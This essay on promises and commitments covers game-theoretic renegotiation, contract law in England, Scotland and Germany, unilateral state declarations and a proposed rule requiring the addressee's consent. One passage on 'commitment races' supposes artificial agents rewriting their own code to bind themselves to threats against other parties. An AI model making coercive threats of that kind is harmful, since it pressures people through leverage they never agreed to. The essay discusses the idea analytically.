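In some games, a duty to give notice removes any temptation to end a commitment. Suppose Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma every week, with the payoffs used earlier, and have a two-key commitment to cooperate. Row gets 3 a week by staying in. If she gives notice before a week's game, Column defects too and each gets 1. Row could get 5 only by defecting without notice, which would be a breach. So if Row keeps her obligations, she has no reason to end the commitment. But the commitment doesn't change the payoffs,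 so Column still has to trust her not to defect without notice.

Notice is worth much less if it comes too late for the other person to use. If Sam has given up his flat because Agnes offered him her spare room, it helps him little if she tells him on the doorstep that she is about to let it to somebody else. A tenancy that either side can end with a month's notice deals with this by delaying the release. During that month the tenant can't get out of the rent alone, so in Molina's terms she holds only one of the keys until the month ends.

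### When both sides want to cancel

An ordinary promise is firmer than a two-key commitment because the promisor can't end it alone. But the two parties can end it together, which can defeat its purpose if they made it to influence somebody else.

Suppose a firm is the only seller in a town and earns 10. If a rival enters and the firm keeps its prices up, the firm earns 4 and the rival earns 3. If the firm starts a price war instead, the firm earns 1 and the rival loses 2. The firm would like to threaten a price war, but once the rival has entered, the firm earns more by keeping its prices up, and the rival knows this.

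So the firm signs a contract with its bank. If the rival enters and the firm does not start a price war, the firm must pay the bank 5. Keeping prices up would then leave the firm with −1, so it would fight. A rival that believed the contract would stay in force would not enter.

But suppose the rival enters anyway. If the contract stands, the firm fights and earns 1, and the bank gets nothing because the firm has kept its agreement. If the firm pays the bank 1 to cancel the contract and keeps prices up, the firm ends up with 3 and the bank with 1, so both gain. The rival can work this out in advance, so it enters and earns its 3.

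This is *renegotiation*. The buyer's commitment in Schelling's house sale had the same weakness, since the seller could pay the holder of the buyer's bet to cancel it. Here the signatories can change the contract without any prompting from outside. They could add a clause forbidding changes, but they could cancel that clause too. The firm can't free itself alone, but the firm and the bank together are like Hobbes's sovereign, because they can free themselves whenever they both want to.

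The firm needs a partner who would lose by releasing it from the contract. Requiring the rival's consent to any cancellation would not help, because the rival would gladly give it. Suppose instead that the firm makes the same contract with an association of its customers, who would gain 4 from a price war. The firm earns only 3 more by avoiding the war, so it can't offer them enough to give up the contract. The commitment depends on whether the party who can release the firm wants it to do what it said. The bank agreed to the contract as fully as the customers did, but it had no interest in a price war.

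### Who can release a promise to the public?

Someone who wants to be released from a promise to a large group may not know whom to ask. Suppose Ruth owns a wood beside a village of a thousand people. At a public meeting she promises to keep the path through the wood open, and everyone applauds. She also promises each household free firewood every winter. Ten years later she wants to build a house across the path and sell the timber. Assume the applause counted as acceptance, so she is under an obligation.

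| Who can release Ruth? | Firewood | Path |
|---|---|---|
| **Each member** | Households can let her off one by one | She needs everyone's agreement |
| **A majority** | A vote can end deliveries to people who still want them | The people who use the path can be outvoted |
| **A representative** | The village council can give up everybody's firewood | One agreement with the council is enough |
| **Nobody** | She owes firewood even to people who would rather not have it | She can't close the path without breaking her promise, even if it becomes dangerous |

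Letting each member release Ruth works well for the firewood, because she has in effect made a separate promise to each household. But the path is either open or closed for everyone, so all thousand residents would have to agree. If each were 99.5% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance of unanimous agreement would be less than 1%. Any resident could also refuse to agree unless paid.

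A majority vote would be more practical, but it needs a justification. If Ruth made her promise to the village as a body that decides by voting, a vote can release her. If she made it to the residents individually, it is hard to see how 501 people who never go for walks could give away the claim of a woman who takes the path to work every morning.

A representative is the natural choice for an organised group. Hobbes thought that a commonwealth can act only through its representative, and Molina's party board can waive fees because they are owed to the party. The village council may have no such authority over what Ruth owes the residents, and it is much easier to bargain with than they are. If Ruth offers seven councillors a new village hall, they may accept on behalf of people who would rather have kept the path, and her promise is then about as firm as the contract with the bank.

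The difficulty is worse if the promisor is also the representative. Suppose a government promises its citizens never to raise a certain tax. If the government speaks for the citizens, it can release itself on their behalf, as in Hobbes's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* reports a similar argument by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. He thought a citizen could owe duties to the sovereign people because he is only a part of the sovereign, but that the sovereign as a whole could not owe anything to itself. A government that wants its promise to hold therefore has to leave the power of release to someone it doesn't speak for, such as the voters in a referendum.

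Perhaps nobody can release Ruth, especially if she made her promise to everyone who will ever walk through the wood, since most of them can't be asked. Molina allows that people may choose to take on obligations that neither side can end, and suggests that some duties of naturalised citizens are like this. It would be harsh to bind Ruth this strictly over a footpath. If the hillside started to slip, she might be right to close the path, but she would still have broken her word.

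Ruth could have avoided most of this by saying at the meeting who could release her from her promise. Suppose she had promised to keep the path open unless two thirds of the residents voted to release her. The woman who walks to work might still lose the vote, but she couldn't complain that her neighbours had given away something Ruth had promised her unconditionally.

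## When does the law enforce a promise nobody accepted?

Suppose Ruth stops delivering firewood and the villagers sue her. In England they would lose, even though they applauded her promise, because they gave her nothing for it. In Scotland they would not have to show they had accepted it, but they would probably still lose because Ruth never put it in writing. She could have bound herself in either country without anyone's agreement by using the right legal form.

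### Something in return

English judges built up the *common law* by deciding individual cases, and the United States and many other former British colonies adopted it. Under the common law, a contract normally requires an *offer*, an *acceptance* and *consideration*. An offer is a proposal that will bind the person making it if the other person accepts, and the person accepting normally has to tell the person who made the offer.

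Consideration is what one party gives in return for the other's promise. H2O's *Grounds for Enforcing Promises* reprints the usual American definition, which comes from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law. The definition requires a bargain, in which the promisor seeks an act or a return promise in exchange for his own promise, and the other party gives it for that reason. If Agnes promises Sam £1,000 as a gift, he can't sue her for it, even if he said "I accept". He can sue if she promised him the money for his old car, and the court won't ask whether the car is worth that much.

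Silence doesn't normally count as acceptance. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), an uncle offered his nephew £30 15s for a horse and wrote that if he heard no more, he would consider the horse his. The nephew wanted to accept but never replied, and an auctioneer sold the horse to someone else by mistake. The uncle sued the auctioneer and lost, because he could not treat his nephew's silence as acceptance.

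Offers are also easy to withdraw. Suppose a dealer offers Sam a car for £4,000 and promises to keep the offer open until Friday. In England the dealer can still withdraw the offer on Wednesday if he tells Sam before Sam accepts, because Sam paid nothing for the promise to wait. American law makes an exception by binding merchants who put such a promise in a signed document.

Patrick Atiyah, in an extract in H2O's *Grounds for Enforcement*, argues that a bare promise, which nobody has paid for or relied on, deserves little protection. A borrower who doesn't repay £100 keeps a benefit at the lender's expense. A bank that lends money because somebody guaranteed the loan may lose the money if the guarantor backs out. But when a bare promise is broken, the person who received it loses only an expectation, which Atiyah thinks gives her a weak claim. He adds that people soon pay for most promises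 or act on them, so his view mainly affects promises that the promisor quickly withdraws.

In the same collection, Charles Fried replies that benefit and reliance can't explain why promises bind. If you rent the flat next to his because he plays chamber music at home, and the players then start meeting at the cellist's house, he owes you nothing. You relied on him, but he had promised you nothing. Fried seems right that the promise makes a difference, but courts may still have good reason to leave some promises to people's consciences.

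Molina (2025), in *The Conceptual Foundations of Contract Formation*, outlines a different argument for requiring both parties' agreement. A legal right lets its holder have the state use force against somebody, and perhaps no individual can change the rules about force on his own. On this view, Agnes can owe Sam £1,000 just by promising it, but Sam can't have the promise enforced unless he agreed to it or a legislature has made such promises enforceable. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the force would be used against Agnes, who chose to take on the obligation.

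### Accepting by doing

Courts often find an acceptance where nobody has said anything. The best-known example is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in December 1892. The company sold a ball that people held to their noses to inhale carbolic fumes. It advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using the ball three times a day for two weeks, and said it had deposited £1,000 at a bank to show its sincerity. Mrs Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza while still using it, and claimed the reward.

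The company argued that the advertisement was a "mere puff" that nobody should take seriously, but the judges pointed to the bank deposit as evidence that the company meant it. The company also argued that nobody can make a contract with the whole world. Lord Justice Bowen answered that it had made an *offer* to the whole world, and a contract only with those who came forward and met the condition.

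The company also complained that Mrs Carlill had never told it she accepted. Bowen said that notice of acceptance is for the benefit of the person making the offer, who can do without it. Someone who advertises a reward for a lost dog, he reasoned, does not expect everyone who looks for it to write first to accept the offer. As for consideration, Mrs Carlill had taken the trouble to use the ball at the company's request, and the company stood to gain because public use would increase its sales.

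The company said it would have been mad to make such a promise, since it could not check how people used the ball. Bowen replied that people who make extravagant promises probably do so because it pays them.

The Court of Appeal still required acceptance, but Mrs Carlill could accept just by doing what the advertisement asked. She did it because of the advertisement, and it's less clear what happens when someone meets the condition for another reason. Hogg (2010), in *Promise*, notes that no English case clearly settles whether a person who has never heard of a reward can claim it, and cites an Australian case, *R v Clarke* (1927), that suggests not. Clarke gave the police information about a murder to clear himself of suspicion. He had seen the notice of the reward but admitted that he wasn't thinking of it, and the court rejected his claim.

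An offer of this kind also leaves the person who made it free for longer than a promise would. The smoke ball company could have withdrawn its offer before Mrs Carlill started the treatment. Hogg also finds no definitive English ruling on whether it could have done so on the thirteenth day, but Lord Denning's comments in *Errington v Errington* (1952) suggest that it could not. A father had promised his son and daughter-in-law a house if they paid off the mortgage on it. Denning said nobody could revoke the promise once the couple had begun to pay, though it would cease to bind if they stopped. The couple had never promised to finish paying, so for years the promise would bind only one side.

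### Deeds and reliance

In England, someone can make an enforceable promise without getting anything in return by using a *deed*. Under the Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989, the document must make clear that it is meant to be a deed. The person making it must sign it in front of a witness and then "deliver" it, which means showing by words or conduct that he intends it to bind him. The beneficiary doesn't have to sign it, pay for it or know about it. Courts presume that she wants what the deed gives her, but she can disclaim it.

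The common law enforces a promise nobody accepted if the promisor makes it formally enough, such as in a deed. The formality gives people a chance to think before they bind themselves, and it leaves good evidence of what they promised. If Ruth had promised the firewood in a deed, she would have been bound even if the villagers had not applauded.

*Promissory estoppel* protects people who have relied on a promise. H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance* gives the American rule. The promisor must have had reason to expect the promisee, or a third person, to act or refrain from acting because of the promise. One of them must have done so, and enforcing the promise must be the only way to avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy. For example, if Sam gave up his flat because Agnes offered him her spare room, a court might award him the cost of finding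 somewhere else, but not the room.

The same section makes promises to charities binding without proof of reliance. A charity might find it hard to show that it hired a nurse because of one donor's pledge.

The California Supreme Court applied the idea to an offer in 1958. Drennan, a contractor, was preparing a bid for work on a school when Star Paving telephoned with a price of $7,131.60 for the paving. He used this figure in his bid and won the job. The next day Star Paving told him it had made a mistake and wouldn't do the work for less than $15,000. According to the opinion in Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Drennan v Star Paving Co*, Drennan had not accepted the offer by using it in his bid, and he had not paid for an option to accept it later. The court still held Star Paving to its price, because the company should have expected him to rely on it. Drennan had paid another firm $10,948.60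 for the paving, so Star Paving owed him the difference of $3,817.

Molina suggests that in a typical estoppel case the promisee has accepted the promise, since she would hardly rely on it otherwise. This is often true, but the Restatement also protects reliance by a third person, who has no promise to accept. And Drennan relied on Star Paving's price while being careful not to commit himself to hiring the company.

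English law gives less protection to people who rely on promises. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), a husband promised his wife £100 a year as they were getting divorced, and she did not apply to a court for maintenance. She could not sue him for the money. Promissory estoppel could have stopped him from insisting on a right he had told her he would not enforce, but it could not give her a new right to be paid.

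### Promises that bind on their own

Scots law recognises promises as a source of obligation separate from contracts. The seventeenth-century judge Lord Stair distinguished three acts of the will: desiring something, resolving to do it, and engaging oneself to another person to do it. According to *It's in the Post*, Stair thought that one party can engage itself alone, and that only engagement creates an obligation, because it gives somebody else the power to demand performance.

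Scotland guards against hasty promises through the *Requirements of Writing (Scotland) Act 1995*. The Act requires a written document for a *gratuitous* promise, one for which the promisor gets nothing in return, unless the promise is made in the course of business. An unwritten promise can still hold if the recipient has acted on it with the promisor's knowledge and acquiescence, has materially changed position as a result, and would suffer materially if the promisor withdrew. The villagers could use this exception if they had removed their gas boilers because of Ruth's promise, and she knew and did not object.

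In business, a telephone call can be enough to create a binding promise. In the UK Supreme Court case *Carlyle v Royal Bank of Scotland Plc* (2015), a developer wanted to buy a plot of land at Gleneagles, a Scottish golf resort. The seller could buy the plot back at the original price if he didn't build a house on it in time, so he told the bank repeatedly that he didn't want a loan for the land unless it would also lend him the money to build. In June 2007 a bank official rang to say, "it's all approved". The developer committed to the project, but the following year the bank refused to lend him the money to build.

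The trial judge held that the bank had made a binding promise to lend up to £700,000 for the house. An appeal court disagreed, but the UK Supreme Court restored his decision. The difficulty was deciding whether the bank had made a promise at all. Lord Hodge said he might himself have thought that the bank had only reported a decision in principle, but that the trial judge was entitled to read the call as he did. The Law Society of Scotland's *Judge entitled to find bank in breach of loan promise* reports him as saying that in Scots law such a promise binds without consideration.

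Scottish judges look for clear words of commitment. In the Court of Session's *Louise Wyllee Davies against Lorna Mary Cassie* (2025), a farmer had died without a will, leaving more than £2.6 million. A close friend claimed that he had promised her almost all of it. She said he had told her that "everything will be left right for you and the little lad" and that the farms were being left to her. Lord Colbeck dismissed this part of her claim without hearing the evidence because, even if the farmer had said all this, he had not clearly undertaken to do anything. Some remarks sounded like predictions, and others like references to arrangements he had already made.

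An English court might have been more generous to her if she had given up a lot because of what he said. In *Thorner v Major* (2009), the House of Lords awarded a farm to a man who had worked on it unpaid for nearly thirty years, encouraged by a few oblique remarks from its owner. The judges could accept vaguer words because his years of work showed how he had understood them, whereas a Scottish judge deciding whether a promise binds by itself has little evidence except the words.

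That can make judges too strict. *My word is my bond* criticises a 2016 Scottish decision for taking a narrow, technical view of what counts as a promise, and finds the approach in *Carlyle* more realistic. The problem is unavoidable because ordinary speech is ambiguous. Hogg points out in *Promises and Contract Law* that "I will pay you what I owe you next week" can be a promise, a prediction or a statement of intention, depending on the circumstances. He still thinks a one-sided promise often describes people's intentions better than a contract does.

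The Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code that European legal scholars published in 2009, takes the same approach as Scots law. As Hogg quotes it, a unilateral undertaking binds the person who gives it "if it is intended to be legally binding without acceptance". If the beneficiary promptly rejects the resulting right, the code treats the right as though it had never existed. The code isn't law anywhere, and *Unilateral Promises* observes that most European legal systems either recognise only limited kinds of one-sided promise or require acceptance. Italy's civil code, for example, enforces such promises only in the cases it lists, which include some promises to the public.

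Germany also normally requires a contract, but makes an exception for public rewards. Under section 657 of its civil code, someone who publicly announces a reward for an act must pay whoever performs it, even if that person wasn't acting for the sake of the reward. The owner of a lost dog, for example, wants it back whatever the finder's reasons. The owner can withdraw the reward until somebody has done what he asked, unless he has given up that right.

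The table compares how the three legal systems would treat some simple promises on which nobody has yet relied.

| Promise | England | Scotland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes tells Sam she will give him £1,000 | Not enforceable | Not enforceable | Not enforceable |
| She says so in a signed letter | Not enforceable, because it isn't a deed | Enforceable | Not enforceable without a notary |
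| A dealer promises to keep an offer open until Friday | Not enforceable unless the buyer pays for it | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| An owner advertises a reward, and someone who hasn't heard of it finds the dog | Probably not enforceable | Probably enforceable, if the notice is a promise | Enforceable |

None of the three enforces a casual promise of a gift. They differ mainly in what they require, beyond the promise itself, to enforce a promise.

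### When a state speaks to the world

States can also bind themselves by public statements. The leading authority is a pair of 1974 judgments by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states. Australia and New Zealand had sued France in 1973 to stop the atmospheric nuclear tests it had been conducting in the South Pacific since 1966. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not take part.

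In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move its nuclear tests underground after that summer's tests. In July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In September his foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France had taken steps to continue its programme underground. Australia's attorney-general told the Senate that the foreign minister's words fell far short of an undertaking.

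The court held, by nine votes to six, that France had bound itself. A public declaration binds a state that intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts it, replies or gives anything in return. The court said that requiring acceptance would be inconsistent with the unilateral nature of the act. It based the obligation on good faith, because other states are entitled to trust such declarations and to insist that the state keeps to them. It found that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to reconsider. Since Australia and New Zealand now had what they had asked for, the court had nothing left to decide.

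The argument about the act's unilateral nature is circular, because the question was whether a unilateral act could bind. It is also debatable whether France meant to take on a *legal* obligation, since it never said so in any of its statements. But the judgments clearly don't depend on acceptance, since one of the countries with the most to gain had publicly denied that there was any undertaking to accept.

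A later case shows how much depends on the circumstances. The Organisation of African Unity had set up a commission to mediate between Burkina Faso and Mali, which disagreed about part of their frontier. In 1975 Mali's head of state told a news agency that his government would comply even if the commission decided that the frontier ran through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso argued that this statement had bound Mali in advance, while Mali called it a witticism.

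In 1986 a chamber of the International Court of Justice agreed with Mali, saying that judges must be especially cautious about a declaration with no particular recipient. France had also addressed its statements to the whole world, but the chamber thought it had no other good way to bind itself. Negotiating with Australia and New Zealand would have weakened France's claim that the tests were lawful. Mali could have signed an ordinary agreement with Burkina Faso, so the chamber saw no reason to treat an interview as a substitute for one.

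This gives agreement a different role than most philosophical theories of promising do. An addressee's acceptance isn't needed to create the obligation, but its absence can be evidence that the speaker never meant to take one on. The evidence is strong if the speaker could easily have made an agreement and didn't.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew on these cases in its Guiding Principles of 2006. The Principles are not a treaty, but they are the fullest statement of the rules. Only someone with authority to bind the state can make such a declaration, and heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority. The declaration may be oral or written, and may address one state, several, or the international community as a whole. It creates obligations only if it is clear and specific, and any doubt about its scope counts in favour of the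 state that made it.

Under the tenth principle, the state cannot revoke its declaration "arbitrarily". Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms on revocation, how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. If a state declares that ships of every nation may use its canal, and a neighbour builds a port because of it, the state will find it harder to justify closing the canal. Unlike Agnes, who would need Sam's permission, the state can sometimes withdraw without the neighbour's, but it can't release itself at will, as Hobbes's sovereign could.

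### Benefits and burdens

These obligations all fall on the party that makes the declaration. Under the ninth principle, a state's declaration cannot create obligations for other states unless those states have clearly accepted them.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a similar distinction for states that are not parties to a treaty. Under article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for such a state without its consent. If the parties intend to create an obligation for the state, article 35 requires it to accept expressly in writing, but if they intend to give it a right, its assent "shall be presumed so long as the contrary is not indicated" under article 36.

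Suppose two countries on a river agree that a third, downstream, may send its ships through their waters and must dredge its own stretch. If the third country says nothing, it gets the right of passage but has no duty to dredge. The International Law Commission, which drafted these rules, was divided over whether such a right comes from the treaty itself or from the third country's acceptance. It chose to presume assent partly because the two views would hardly ever lead to different results.

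This suggests the general principle that a benefit takes effect unless the addressee rejects it, while a burden takes effect only if she accepts it. The principle fits much of the law already described. A deed benefits people even if they don't know about it, but they can disclaim the benefit. In *Felthouse v Bindley*, the nephew's failure to answer a letter didn't oblige him to give up his horse. Even in Germany, where a gift requires agreement, a giver can set a reasonable deadline for a reply, and the recipient's silence then counts as acceptance.

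The law presumes that people accept benefits because most people want them, and someone who doesn't want one can say so. If it also presumed that people accepted burdens, anybody could impose work on others by sending them letters and waiting.

But a benefit can be hard to tell from a burden. Hogg points out that a debtor whose debt is cancelled may think it more honourable to pay in full. Italy's civil code lets him refuse the cancellation within a reasonable time, as the principle recommends. Rights may also come with conditions, and Article 36 requires a state that uses a right to comply with those the treaty sets. The downstream country might have to pay a toll for each ship, but it can avoid the toll by not sending ships. A duty to dredge whether or not it sends ships would need its written acceptance.

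A benefit can also do harm through its effect on other people's choices, as Row's payments to Column did in Jackson and Wilkie's model. A right to reject the payments would help Column only if it noticed in time what Row was doing. Presuming assent is risky when the addressee has to think several moves ahead to know whether she is better off.

Benefits that people acquire without accepting them may be easier to take away. Under article 37 of the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty normally need an outside state's consent to change an obligation it has accepted, but they can withdraw a right without its consent unless they intended the right to be irrevocable. England has a similar rule for contracts that benefit an outsider. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, the outsider can acquire a right without accepting it, but the parties can generally withdraw or change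 that right until she tells the promisor that she assents, or relies on the contract in a way that the promisor knows about or should have foreseen.

The principle also covers only legal burdens. If two countries abolish tariffs on each other's wheat, farmers in a third country may lose their best customers. But the treaty places no new obligation on their government, so article 35 does not require its consent.

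## Should a commitment count only if those it addresses consent?

Under English law, a deed can bind its maker before the beneficiary has heard of it. Schelling's house buyer bound himself with a bet that the seller would gladly have cancelled. Under the *consent rule*, people should act as though a commitment had never been made unless its addressee has freely agreed to it, so neither of these commitments would count.

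The rule is about how to respond to commitments, so it allows that a buyer can make a bet without the seller's consent. Nobody may hold a party to an obligation that the addressee never agreed to, and an addressee shouldn't yield to a strategic commitment she never agreed to. The house seller should ask for as much as he would have without the bet, even though the buyer now loses money at any price above $16,000. Selling for $16,000 would mean that he agreed to that price, but not that he agreed to the bet.

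I pieced this form of the rule together from the views of people who defend parts of it. Thomson and Owens require acceptance, but only for promises. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, defends a wider norm of respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means approaching it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch doesn't apply this norm to commitments, and it may not cover them. The buyer's bet changes only his own payoffs, and he could fairly say that what he is willing to spend falls within his own boundary.

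A commenter on Samin (2024), *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, comes closer to the consent rule. The commenter thinks parties who respect each other should stop trying to shape each other's incentives, even in welcome ways, because this is a kind of manipulation. They should negotiate instead, so that each can make an informed choice. That would rule out Schelling's bet, but it also seems to rule out offering a reward for a lost dog.

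### The race to commit first

The strategic case for requiring consent is that without it, if people yield to whichever commitment came first, everyone has a reason to commit early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers parties who look only at the expected consequences of each choice and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and not retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more.

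What each party knows when it commits matters more than when it commits. A party that hasn't yet learned of the other's commitment can't give in to it. So each wants to bind itself before learning much about the other, and hopes the other will learn of its commitment in time to adjust. Both would do better if they studied the situation before committing, but a party that does so may let the other commit first.

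In Kokotajlo's example of how this can go wrong, two parties bind themselves to punish bullying but define it differently. He takes their definitions from bargaining theory. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Suppose two farmers, a woman and a man, share a well that yields 12 barrels of water a day. She could use all 12, but he could use only 6. Each farmer's payoff is the number of barrels that farmer uses, and neither gets any water unless they agree. The Nash solution gives them 6 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her 8 and him 4, two thirds of what each could use. If she has bound herself to fight anyone who leaves her less than 8, and he has bound himself to fight anyone who leaves him less than 6, each thinks the other is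 the bully, and they would need 14 barrels a day to avoid a fight.

Kokotajlo was mainly worried about artificial agents that could bind themselves by rewriting their own code. People find it harder to bind themselves. For example, a friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't commit herself to it. He says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

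*Commitment Races are a technical problem* (2025) proposed, roughly, that a party could try to stay out of a commitment race by settling its own commitments before it thinks about anyone else's. Its author then began to doubt that a party could choose a sensible commitment without a fairly accurate picture of the other side, and a few days later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

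The consent rule would remove the reason to race to commit first, because nobody would yield to a commitment they hadn't agreed to. A party could then take its time, but only if it were confident that the others followed the rule.

People with a right to refuse can also commit in advance to using it. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, study groups that bargain over several rounds. Before each vote, players can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than a certain amount, and each declaration has some chance of binding the player who makes it. If everyone has to agree to a deal, the model always has an inefficient equilibrium. It has efficient ones only if the declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough.

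### Ten dollars

The ultimatum game shows what a party could lose by refusing to yield. In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) describes the usual version, which is played only once. A proposer offers a responder a share of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if he refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose the proposer commits herself to keeping $9. A responder who looks only at the consequences takes the remaining $1 because it is better than nothing. A proposer who knows this will always keep $9. Under the consent rule, the responder should do what he would have done if she were still free to offer more. If he would have held out for $5, he refuses the $1 and both get nothing. A proposer who expects this will offer $5.

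Yudkowsky's reply to the worry about commitment races is similar. He thinks sound agents wouldn't reward such commitments, so nobody would gain by making them. But rather than always refusing an unfair offer, his responder accepts it with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better on average to offer half. If she offers $1, she keeps $9 when he accepts, so he accepts with a probability just under 5/9. The table uses round percentages.

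| Offer | Chance that he accepts | She expects | He expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

She does best by offering $5. If she offers $4, perhaps because she thinks it is fair, they still reach a deal five times out of six.

People in experiments behave a little like this. According to *Ultimatum Game*, they almost always accept $5, and they reject offers more often as the offers get lower. They may reject low offers simply because they are annoyed. The theory behind the policy is also unfinished. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* applies it to voters bargaining with a presidential candidate, but acknowledges that nobody can yet prove the theorems it needs.

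The proposer can exploit this policy if she can make a second offer. Suppose she offers $1 and, if he refuses, $5. If he would accept the $5, she expects $7.20 and he expects only $2.80. To prevent this, he could refuse every later offer, even a fair one. But as people pointed out in the discussion of Samin's post, a proposer sometimes has an honest reason to raise her offer, such as learning more about what the goods are worth. The responder can't always tell this from a bargaining trick.

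### What if they disagree about what is fair?

An equal split is an obvious standard for dividing $10, but the farmers at the well have no such standard. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests that you accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain you consider fair.

She thinks a fair split is 8 barrels for her and 4 for him, so she can accept less than 8 if he gets less than 4. He thinks they should have 6 each, so he can accept less than 6 if she also gets less than 6. They could settle on 5.9 barrels for her and 3.9 for him, leaving about two barrels a day in the well. This is wasteful but much better than fighting, and neither farmer gains from a self-serving idea of fairness.

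One reader of Yudkowsky's post proposed giving each party what the other thinks it deserves, which would be 6 barrels for her and 4 for him. Another objected that this lets each side hurt the other without losing anything itself. If she decided that he deserved only 2 barrels, he would get 2 and she would still get 6. In Yudkowsky's version, each step away from fairness leaves both of them with less. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes his idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

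Parties may not think in terms of fairness at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"* suggests asking instead which commitments they expect to turn out well, which depends on what each believes about the other. A target who will refuse whatever happens gives people a reason not to threaten him. But as another comment on Samin's post points out, someone who will carry out her threats whatever happens gives targets a reason to give in. Each side wants the other to adjust. Targets may have an advantage because they can cooperate with one another, but the commenter thinks other considerations could favour the threatener.

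A target's refusal to give in to a threat usually depends on a one-sided commitment, just as the threat does, so requiring consent doesn't settle the contest between them. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* gives the example of a blackmailer who can predict almost perfectly whether you would pay him $100 to keep an embarrassing secret. Making the threat costs him a little, so he won't bother if he predicts that you would refuse. You therefore do better to commit beforehand not to pay, which you can do without his agreement, since he wouldn't give it.

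If the blackmailer followed the consent rule, he would have to ignore your commitment and make his threat anyway. You could answer that your commitment only restores what would have happened if he had left you alone. That seems right, but the argument is about which commitments are legitimate and doesn't depend on anybody's consent.

### Boulders, invaders and gifts

You should get out of the way of a boulder rolling towards you, whether or not you consented to it. In the discussion of his post, Samin accepts this for natural boulders but not for ones that somebody set rolling to make you move. But a boulder already on its way will crush you whoever pushed it, even if a reputation for standing still may well discourage people from pushing one. Treating the two differently also gives people a reason to disguise threats as accidents, or to send someone who has no power to negotiate. One commenter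 compares sending such a person to using customer service staff whose main job is to send people away with nothing.

Yudkowsky's policy works better with physical commitments because it lets people give way most of the time. With the payoffs used earlier for the game of chicken, a driver facing someone who has thrown away his steering wheel would swerve 74% of the time. The driver without a wheel would then average 2.96, slightly less than the 3 he would have got if both had swerved. The two would still crash 26% of the time. If the driver without a wheel lost 100 points in a crash, swerving 99% of the time would be enough to keep his average below 3.

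Deterrence is a harder case for the consent rule. Suppose a country would gain 5 by taking an island without a fight and lose 3 if there were a fight. The islanders would lose 5 by surrendering and 6 by fighting. They would surrender if invaded, so the country invades. If they can bind themselves to fight, it stays away. But the country would never consent to that commitment, so under the consent rule it should act as though the islanders were still free to surrender. It then invades, the islanders fight, and both do worse than if it had stayed away. Aggressors may be the people least likely to follow a rule about consent, but any who did would also be worse off in cases like this.

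With gifts, the consent rule is mostly a nuisance. Suppose an aunt signs a deed promising to pay her niece's university fees. The niece can usually accept as soon as she hears about it, so the rule makes little difference to her. But she can't accept yet if she is two years old, or if her aunt wants to keep the gift secret until she is eighteen. Until she accepts, nobody should count on the money, including her parents, who are deciding whether to save for the fees themselves.

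Some addressees can't be asked for their consent, such as the next head of the village school or the people who will live beside a lake in a hundred years. One answer is to consider what they *would* accept. Critch similarly suggests that civilisations that can't contact each other could still work out which norms the others would endorse. This is a sensible way to find out whether a commitment would be welcome. But it gives the lake's future residents no control, because they haven't decided anything, and giving addressees some control was part of the reason for requiring acceptance.

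### Agreeing at gunpoint

The consent rule includes the words "freely agreed" because it would otherwise reward people for forcing others to agree. In *On Coerced Promises*, Chwang imagines a mugger whose victim has no money with her. He makes her promise at gunpoint to post him some the next day, then leaves the country, so he can't threaten her again.

Chwang argues that her promise gives her no new moral reason to pay. Promising is valuable because it lets people take on obligations by their own choice, and the mugger has taken that choice away. In Chwang's view, only uncoerced promises create promissory obligations, so she has no such obligation for the wrongness of the threat to outweigh. He compares this to medical consent. If a parent bullies a child into agreeing to have her tonsils out, the surgeon may still have good reason to operate, but the child's "yes" isn't part of it. By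 the same reasoning, an addressee's acceptance shouldn't count if somebody got it by threatening her.

The main objection is that victims might be safer if coerced promises bound them. The mugger may shoot someone who can't give him a guarantee, and Schelling's kidnapper would free his prisoner if the prisoner could bind himself not to talk. Chwang replies that a rule against enforcing any coerced promise may still be best overall, because exceptions for desperate cases would give criminals a reason to make their cases more desperate. This is a good argument for the general rule, but the rule would still prevent Schelling's prisoner from making the binding promise that would free him.

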